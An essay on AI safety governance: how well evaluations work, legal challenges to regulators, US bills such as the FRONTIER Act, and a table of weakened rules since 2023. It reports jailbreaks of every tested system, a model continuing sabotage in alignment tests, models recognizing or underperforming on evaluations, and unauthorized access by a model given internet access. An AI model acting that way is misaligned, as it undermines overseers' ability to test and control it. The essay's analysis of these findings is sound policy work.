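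The effort also produced, or at least coincided with, a measurable improvement. The institute's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The government was praising its own institute, and several hours is not long for a determined criminal. But the comparison is sound within those limits, because similar testers did a similar job on both generations.

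Comparisons are more trustworthy than absolute rates in alignment testing too. In one evaluation, UK AISI measured how often a model would continue sabotage that was already under way. It reported that Mythos Preview did so at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not show the same tendency. All three models faced the same scenarios, so the difference needs explaining even if the scenarios were artificial. Such a comparison can still mislead, though, if one model is much better than another at recognizing that it is being tested.

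The July incident was an uncomfortable success, because a government test that gave Mythos 5 real internet access exposed behavior that Anthropic and the institute each went on to investigate. Both published their findings. Developers have also begun to treat evaluation awareness as something they must report on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and another on testing by independent outsiders.

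### Are the methods good enough for the duties now in law?

The best defense of current methods is that the law requires little of them. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, so the standard is what testers can do today. California requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it. Neither law requires a developer to prove that a model is safe or treats a passed test as official approval.

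The thresholds need even less precision. To find out whether it must notify the Commission, a developer only has to add up its own training operations, and an error of 30% matters only for the few models near the threshold. If a harmless model is over the threshold, a company with ample resources has to do some paperwork and run a few tests, and an EU developer can ask for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as a first filter, and it still works as one, provided somebody keeps updating the threshold.

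Officials are also most likely to take enforcement action after a test has found something, and positive findings are more reliable than negative ones. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model because testers had used it to break into a replica of a hospital network, the developer would struggle to blame the test's methods. A test that misses 40% of dangerous models is still useful, and few people would abolish airport scanners with the same miss rate if the alternative was no scanner.

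This defense is persuasive for notification duties, capability tests and safeguard tests, but it should not be extended to everything in the statutes, because some duties concern a model that hides what it is doing. Seth and Sankarapu's complaint that laws now require evidence no behavioral test can supply applies fully to those duties. The state laws, for example, count a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk and require a company to say in its plan how it would assess that risk. At present, the company would have to rely heavily on alignment tests that the model may well recognize as tests.

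Incident reports have a similar weakness. California's duty to report deceptive models, for example, covers only deception that a developer notices. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts for cases of unauthorized access and found three. It had overlooked another set of transcripts of runs with internet access, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were gathering files for an outside evaluator.

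## Which risk binds, and how do legal and technical weakness interact?

A safety institution protects people only if its legal authority holds, officials then fund and use it, and its tests then catch the danger. Let L, P and T be the chances of these, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. Then:

Protection = L × P × T

A hypothetical regulator with L = 0.7, P = 0.4 and T = 0.5 has a protection of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, so it would catch about one danger in seven. Suppose its supporters have enough money and influence for one reform.

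| Reform | Change | New protection | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the regulator certain to survive in court | L from 0.7 to 1 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Win steadier funding and use | P from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.245 | 75% |
| Build better tests | T from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.224 | 60% |

The binding risk here is political. Because the three chances multiply, raising P from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies protection by 1.75, whatever L and T are. The best reform is therefore the one with the largest proportional gain that supporters can achieve. L cannot rise above 1, so no legal reform alone could improve this regulator's protection by more than 43%. If nobody could realistically raise P above 0.45, doing so would improve protection by only 12.5%, and technical weakness would bind even though P was still the lowest of the three.

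A different rule applies if one cause drives all three outcomes. For example, public concern about AI might decide whether the government defends the regulator well in court, whether ministers fund it and whether good engineers want to work there. The outcomes would then tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, if each number is the chance of one outcome taken alone, the chance that everything goes right is the lowest of the three, 0.4. Neither certain victory in court nor better tests would raise it. Increasing P to 0.7 would raise that chance only to 0.5, because T would then be the lowest number. If P could rise only to 0.45, politics would still bind, because no other reform would help.

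Real institutions probably fall somewhere between the two rules. Both also assume that a reform changes only one number, which is often wrong for law and testing.

### When weak evidence loses in court

An agency with clear authority from Congress can still lose in court because its evidence is poor. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal judges to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) identifies *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety, as the leading explanation of this test. An agency fails if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

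Judges review the reasons the agency gave at the time, and are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice. Government lawyers cannot supply better reasons later. The agency also has to answer significant public comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably not adequately answered one such comment. An agency that loses can usually try again with a better explanation.

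The best-known warning for a safety agency is *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). In 1989, after ten years of work on asbestos and a panel review of more than a hundred studies, the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban.

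The judges accepted that asbestos kills but objected to how the EPA had reached its decision. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection, but the EPA had only compared a total ban with having no new rules. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. It had also refused to weigh the harm from substitutes, some of which cause cancer.

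Some of the agency's arithmetic was also weak. It counted lives saved only until 2000, then used the lives it expected to save later to justify high costs. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would have cost $43 million to $76 million for each of about three lives saved. The agency also relied on exposure estimates that it released only after the public hearings were over.

The EPA faced a harder test than most agencies do because Congress had required "substantial evidence" for rules under this Act, which the court treated as stricter than the ordinary standard. After a clarification (reprinted in *Environmental Law Reporter*, 1992), the ban survived mainly for products that had already left the market. The agency could have gathered the missing evidence and tried again, but it gave up. Rothschild (2024) describes the Act as a law that people long considered a dead letter. Congress removed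 the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States in 2024, 33 years after the ruling.

*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) shows that a court can strike down a rule for weak analysis even when Congress has clearly authorized it. In 2010 Congress expressly allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies list shareholders' candidates for the board alongside their own. Weeks later the SEC adopted such a rule for shareholders who had held at least 3% of the votes for three years. Two business groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down within a year.

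Federal law requires the SEC to consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and investment, and the court found that it had done this badly. The SEC predicted that boards might not spend much to oppose shareholders' candidates, which the judges called "mere speculation". Figures from earlier contests were available, ranging from $800,000 to $3 million at smaller companies and from $4 million to $14 million at larger ones. The SEC also claimed that the rule would improve companies' performance, but it relied on two studies the judges found unpersuasive and dismissed many others that reached the opposite conclusion.

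Brown (2012), a critic of the ruling, points out that the SEC had published 80 pages of cost-benefit analysis, and that the word "deference" never appears in the opinion. The criticism has some force, because judges who are supposed to respect an agency's judgment went through its choice of studies in detail. But a safety agency has to plan for judges who may review its work just as closely. The SEC never adopted the rule again, although many large companies later accepted similar arrangements under pressure from investors.

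#### What this would mean for an AI rule

Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to keep dangerous models off the market, and the department proposed to ban the sale of any model that could break into a replica of a corporate network. Developers could challenge the ban with arguments that safety researchers also make. They could say that the replica was easier to attack than a real network, or that models behave differently when a task looks like a test. If the ban covered only models above a compute threshold, they could add that the threshold doesn't count the compute used when a model runs. The department would have to answer each point in writing before it finished the rule.

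A ban might also push customers from an American model to a Chinese one whose weights anyone can download and whose safeguards anyone can remove. If the department had never considered this substitution, a court could reject the ban for much the same reason that one rejected the asbestos ban.

An agency's rule can survive these problems in court. Even in the asbestos case, the judges accepted that an agency can act without precise figures if it explains its reasoning clearly, and courts sometimes give extra weight to agencies' scientific predictions. A department that admitted how often its tests might miss a danger, and explained why a flawed test was better than none, would be in a fairly strong position. That position would be weaker if Congress had copied the words "least burdensome" or "substantial evidence" into the statute.

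The risk of a lawsuit also lasts longer than it used to. The ordinary deadline for suing over a federal rule is six years, but in *Corner Post* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule first harms the company that sues. A company founded ten years after an AI rule took effect could still challenge it, unless Congress had set a different deadline.

Some kinds of AI oversight largely avoid this review. It applies to agencies, not legislatures, so nobody can use it against the compute thresholds that California, New York and Illinois wrote into their statutes. Courts have also refused to review some agency publications and press releases, which probably protects the US center's assessments of models. The government's action against Fable and Mythos was mostly protected too, because Congress exempted export controls from most such lawsuits. Without that exemption,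 the dispute over what the testers found would have been central to any case.

Weak evidence can make a statute vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies behind it showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. California would face similar questions about the evidence for its AI safety plans if a court applied strict scrutiny to them.

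Better tests can therefore raise L as well as T. If they raised the invented regulator's T to 0.8, and the resulting evidence raised its L to 0.8, protection would reach 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256, slightly more than the political reform achieves.

### When a lack of legal power weakens the tests

Testers without legal power get whatever time and access the developer offers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch and often can only send it questions through the developer's servers. Developers sometimes update the model during testing, which makes the earlier results useless. Some switch to a weaker version without warning when their servers are busy, or limit how many questions a tester can send. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that with fuller access,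 tests would miss fewer dangers, but the risk of leaks would rise slightly and developers would have to spend staff time on it.

One can calculate how a developer's limits on time and access affect test results. Suppose one run of a long hacking exercise takes a day. If the developer allows ten runs at once for two weeks, testers get 140 runs. If the model behaves well in all of them, its true rate of bad behavior could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With only two runs at once, testers get 28, and the rate could be as high as 10% even if the model behaves well in all of them.

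The AP's November story on the US center, carried by ABC News, compares the center with the highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. That agency can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer, but an advanced model is not for sale before its developer releases it.

In September 2026, the UK's institute found out how much it depends on developers' consent. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute had no legal means of objecting. The Trump administration had reversed its request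 by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that reliance on developers' goodwill threatens the way the institute works. But on December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests because Britain could lose access to models developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

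Reynolds is right that a British law could not force an American company to hand over a model it was willing to keep out of Britain. But the threat to leave is not as credible as it sounds, because the EU has imposed compulsory duties on the same developers and they still sell there. The EU is a much larger market, though, and a developer caught between a British order and a White House request would probably obey the White House. Developers would find it harder to leave the market over a joint testing requirement with the EU than over a British one.

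Legal power also affects staffing. New York and Illinois can make developers pay for their own oversight, but an institute that works by consent cannot charge the companies it tests, so it depends on the annual budget. Building a skilled staff takes time even with a generous budget, and Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the US government needs to start rebuilding its expertise now.

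All of this would appear in the model as a low T, and someone who saw only the number might blame the testers. If a statute made the invented regulator's authority certain and also gave it compulsory access that raised T from 0.5 to 0.65, protection would be 1 × 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26. Legal reform gave the smallest gain in the original example, but with this increase in T it would give a larger gain than either of the other two.

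### What has weakened AI safety rules since 2023

The next table lists events that ended or weakened an existing body or rule and classifies each by its immediate cause. It uses a broad definition of safety, so it includes laws on deepfakes and discrimination. It leaves out failed bills and the resignation of the US center's second head in 2026, whose cause is disputed.

| When | Body or rule | What happened | Class | Other weakness that helped |
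|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US duty to report training runs | Trump revoked the order behind it | Political | Legal: no statute required the reports |
| February 2025 | UK institute | Ministers took "Safety" out of its name | Political | Legal: no statute names it |
| May 2025 | US AI Diffusion Rule | Officials stopped enforcing it | Political | None clear |
| June 2025 and autumn 2026 | US center | The administration renamed it twice | Political | Legal: no statute names it |
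| August 2025 | California's two election deepfake laws | A federal judge struck them down | Legal | None clear |
| March 2026 | New York's ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Legislators removed it in a deal with the governor | Political | Perhaps legal: the ban was open to a free speech challenge |
| April 2026 | US center | The White House removed its head after four days | Political | None clear |
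| April 2026 onward | Colorado AI Act | The state held off enforcement against xAI and retreated | Political | Legal: xAI had sued |
| June 2026 | US center's public reports | Officials told it to pause them | Political | Legal: no duty to publish |
| July 2026 | EU rules on high-risk AI | Legislators postponed them by 12 to 16 months | Political | Technical: standards were not ready |
| July 2026 | EU code of practice for model developers | Legislators removed the power to make it binding | Political | None clear |
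| August 2026 | GOLD EAGLE, the US clearinghouse for software flaws | Officials reduced its role | Political | None clear |
| August to October 2026 | UK institute's riskiest cyber tests | The institute paused them after one affected real targets | Technical | None clear |
| September to October 2026 | UK institute's early access to American models | The White House asked developers to withhold them | Political | Legal: no power to demand access |
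| Autumn 2026 | US center | Officials began reporting informally to the White House | Political | None clear |

By immediate cause, thirteen of the fifteen rows are political, one is legal and one is technical. The legal row concerns deepfakes, so no court has yet ended a rule on the most advanced models. But legal weakness also contributed in six of the thirteen political cases, and perhaps in New York's as well.

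The thirteen political cases are also not fully independent, because the Trump administration was responsible for eight of them. A different result in the 2024 election might have prevented more than half. The rows vary a lot in importance. The loss of the reporting duty ended the federal government's only compulsory source of information about large training runs, while renaming the British institute changed little by itself.

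The most serious bias in the tally is that it undercounts technical failures. Reporters usually hear within days when the White House dismisses an official, but nobody learns that a test missed a dangerous ability until the model does harm or a better test comes along. The tally's only technical row is there because the British test affected real organizations, so its failure could not go unnoticed. The tally is therefore some evidence about L and P, but almost none about T.

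It probably also understates legal failure, because few of the duties are old enough for a court to have ruled on them. The state laws on frontier models and the EU's enforcement powers either took effect in 2026 or have yet to start. A court struck down the EPA's asbestos ban two years after the agency issued it, and a challenge to a consumer bureau demand took three years to reach a Supreme Court decision. A legal failure could also come without a lawsuit, if Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse on December 11.

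Legal risk also has early effects that the tally does not record. Lawmakers who expect a lawsuit may write a weaker rule or none, just as agencies choose legally safer readings of their statutes when judges stop deferring to them. California does not let officials reject a weak safety plan, a power that would be easier to challenge in court as a restraint on speech. It is hard to know how much of that caution came from fear of the courts and how much from industry lobbying, since legislators had reason to worry about both. The historical record of agency closures does, however, agree with the tally on the narrower comparison between politicians and judges.

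## What would make safety institutions harder to undo?

Legal weakness contributed to about half of the political losses since 2023, so a better statute could have prevented some of them. Members of Congress proposed several such statutes in 2026, but none appears to have passed either chamber by early December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Sponsors of any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, elected in midterms that the Democrats won.

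### The proposals in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the lead sponsor of the three most detailed texts, all from the U.S. House of Representatives. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the US center into law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a much broader discussion draft, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan. In July the two introduced a revised version of the draft's rules on advanced models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has three sponsors from each party and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

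| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | House Science Committee approved it in June | Draft released in June | Introduced in July |
| Duties on developers | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | The same, plus emergency orders to stop a model |
| Money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Registration fees; no sum authorized |
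| Expiry | After five years | After three years | None |
| State laws | Left in place | No state laws aimed at model development for three years | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would fix the most obvious gap, the lack of any statute that names the center. It would also include the center's director in White House discussions of AI policy, where the center had little influence during the dispute over Fable. But the bill would allow the director to publish assessments without requiring it, so the pause on public reports in June 2026 would still have been lawful. The bill would stop any government from using information that a developer shares with the center to regulate the developer's related activity. If the center's own test results counted as such information, a test that found a serious danger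 could not support a rule or a fine.

The Great American AI Act draft would put reporting duties into a statute, whereas Biden's 2023 order had no statute behind it. But the draft's ban on state laws would start on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety plans. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the ban could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If so, there might be no enforceable safety plans for the first year, then federal plans for two years before the whole arrangement expired.

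The FRONTIER Act would replace the improvised use of export law against Fable and Mythos with a defined procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way, and a developer could sue if one tried.

Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order on March 1. The developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse on April 15 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. Before a final order, a court could hear only constitutional objections. The order against Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar one could end before any judge looked at the evidence.

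That delay is also the bill's main legal weakness. In the 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly, but under this bill the developer would have to sue. If judges treated releasing a model as speech, the provisional orders would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes another July bill that would let the government shut down risky models, which would raise the same problem.

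Less is settled about the autumn proposals. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, which would impose mandatory requirements. Clear duties from Congress would remove the doubt about whether a president can compel testing, but developers could challenge those duties on constitutional grounds, which they mostly cannot do with a voluntary scheme.

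In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A framework has no legal force, so its effect on the center and the reporting rules depends on the bill that follows. The House proposal would fix a weakness that the other bills mostly leave alone, because injured people could sue even if officials chose not to enforce the law. But it would work only after someone was hurt, and that person would normally have to prove that the model caused the harm.

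Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

With evaluators inside the labs, testers would no longer depend on whatever access a developer offers. But this would raise Fourth Amendment questions, since a permanent inspector is a bigger intrusion than one test before one release. The fixed wait would be easier to defend in court than the power to block training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford, although the plan would bind Anthropic too.

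### Tools for a durable statute

Congress could fix many of these weaknesses by drafting laws more carefully. An explicit grant of power is the best protection in court, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for major agency actions. The FRONTIER Act would order the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety plans within 180 days, a power that California's officials lack.

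The FRONTIER Act's drafting is careless in places, though. The clause on raising the compute threshold refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions are in numbered paragraphs, not lettered subsections. The twelfth paragraph defines a frontier model, and *l* is the twelfth letter, so a judge would probably treat this as a slip, but a developer's lawyers would still bring it up.

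The bill also has no severability clause. Courts usually sever invalid provisions anyway, as the Supreme Court did with the audit oversight board. But if a court struck down the duty to publish safety plans as compelled speech and left the rest of the Act intact, the ban on state rules would remain, and neither the federal government nor the states could require a published plan. Congress could avoid this by suspending the ban whenever the matching federal duty is not in force.

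Findings are statements of fact that Congress puts into a law to justify it. The findings for the draft's ban on state laws concern the need for uniform national rules, not the danger of advanced models. The FRONTIER Act has no findings, though its definitions repeatedly mention "interstate or foreign commerce". That wording would help answer the argument that succeeded in Alabama against requiring companies to report their owners.

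Detailed evidence protects a law in court better than congressional findings alone. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down part of the Violence Against Women Act despite extensive findings. In 1997 it upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, relying partly on evidence that Congress had gathered over three years of hearings. A similar record on AI could include the British institute's results and the incidents of summer 2026.

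Officials also need evidence for each order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must apply relevant test methods before issuing a final order, but only if the Secretary has already published them. This gives officials a small reason not to publish, which a deadline for publishing the methods would remove.

Letting officials update thresholds by rule would keep a law from going out of date. The FRONTIER Act does this but only lets them raise the thresholds, when they would need to lower them because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. A hostile official could raise the compute threshold, but only after taking public comments and explaining why the new level still covered the models that present catastrophic risk. Congress could let officials move the threshold in either direction under the same test and limit the size of each change.

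An institution with more than one source of funding is harder to defund. The Great American AI Act draft would let the center charge auditors and large developers fees, and spend the money without another vote in Congress. The center could then keep operating on fees if one chamber refused to fund it, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that this design is lawful. Congress could still cut the fees later, and a center that depends on developers' money might hesitate to upset them.

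The AI Security and Innovation Act has no such second source. It would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" in committee and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he later withdrew. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

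A short expiry date could leave the center worse off. It has no end date now because it operates under NIST's general statutes. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give it its own statute, which would expire after five years. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to keep the center could probably run it under the general statutes again, but one who wanted to close it could point out that Congress had let its statute lapse. Similar deadlines have forced Congress to renew the Defense Production Act repeatedly. If Congress wants a regular review, it could require one without making the law expire.

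Recent rulings have weakened the director's protection from dismissal more than any other safeguard. Congress may still be able to protect the head of the center after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but none of the three bills would do so. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the center's director or, under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary for AI Security, and could presumably dismiss either.

Congress could instead require advance notice and reasons for a dismissal, but this is weak protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, without the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Congress would probably do better to place duties on the center itself, such as publishing each assessment within 60 days, because they would also bind the next director.

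### The case against a statute

Voluntary arrangements give courts little to strike down. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) notes that the president may lack the power to make developers join the June framework without new legislation, so keeping it voluntary may keep it lawful. The law firm doubts that the framework will achieve much, since developers competing for customers may not want to wait 30 days for a review. Avoiding legal challenges also offers limited protection, because courts have rarely undone safety institutions since 2023.

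A statute could also lock in poor methods. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The center would have to test the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, finds that the plan's most important requirements depend on methods that do not exist yet. For example, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control.

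Officials would also have to take public comments each time they revised a binding rule. Khan adds that even definitions can take years. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of which incidents count was still not settled. Bad wording can last even longer, as the "least burdensome" requirement in the asbestos law did. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the methods to guidance, as the EU did by requiring tests that reflect the state of the art. But officials then find it harder to punish a developer for ignoring the guidance.

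The objection I find hardest to answer is that a weak federal law could displace stronger state ones.

 

Khan warns that if Congress removes state laws before federal tests and standards are ready, there will be a period with neither in force. The FRONTIER Act carries this risk because its ban on state rules would begin at once and never expire, while safety plans would not be due for a year. The ban covers state laws that impose "new" obligations, so lawyers could also spend years arguing over whether the obligations in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, count as new.

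Federal preemption of state AI laws has critics among both parties' usual allies. One advocacy group called the Great American AI Act draft's ban on state laws "a generational mistake", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would let states keep regulating how companies use models, but the American Civil Liberties Union argues that this power would be largely illusory because unlawful behavior can become part of a model during development.

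The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the state laws in other respects. Officials would set minimum standards, and each day of a breach would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law, which would matter if the Justice Department lost interest in enforcing it. But once the Justice Department sued a developer, the states could not, so a lenient settlement could end the matter. Congress could answer much of the objection by delaying the ban on state laws until the federal duties were working.

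### Private auditors and contracts as fallbacks

If government testers lose their funding or independence, private auditors could do some of their work. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer had followed its own plan and whether its safeguards were adequate. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a market for verifiers.

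Licensed verifiers would depend heavily on the officials who license them. The duty to hire a verifier would start a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients, so an Under Secretary who licensed nobody could keep the duty from ever starting. Even a conscientious Under Secretary might have trouble granting a license, because doing so requires finding that the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and current tests can hardly support such a finding.

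Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, as companies did with their accountants before the Enron scandal. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest, but people harmed in a catastrophe could sue verifiers only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The main incentive for verifiers to stay honest would therefore have to be the threat of losing their license. Khan suggests that with only about five leading labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent.

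Without a new statute, an agency that buys AI services could use its contracts to require developers to let the US center test each model first. A court would probably accept this as an ordinary condition of purchase, but the condition would have to concern the product. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups receiving money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, so a contract that required a developer to endorse official views on AI risk would be vulnerable to a legal challenge.

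Contracts that require safety tests work only while developers want the government's business and officials want the tests. A new administration could leave the testing clause out of the next contract without asking Congress or making a decision that a court could review. Contracts also would not cover a developer that sells nothing to the government, or a foreign model that anyone can download. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials can also use the government's buying power to push a developer to drop its own limits.
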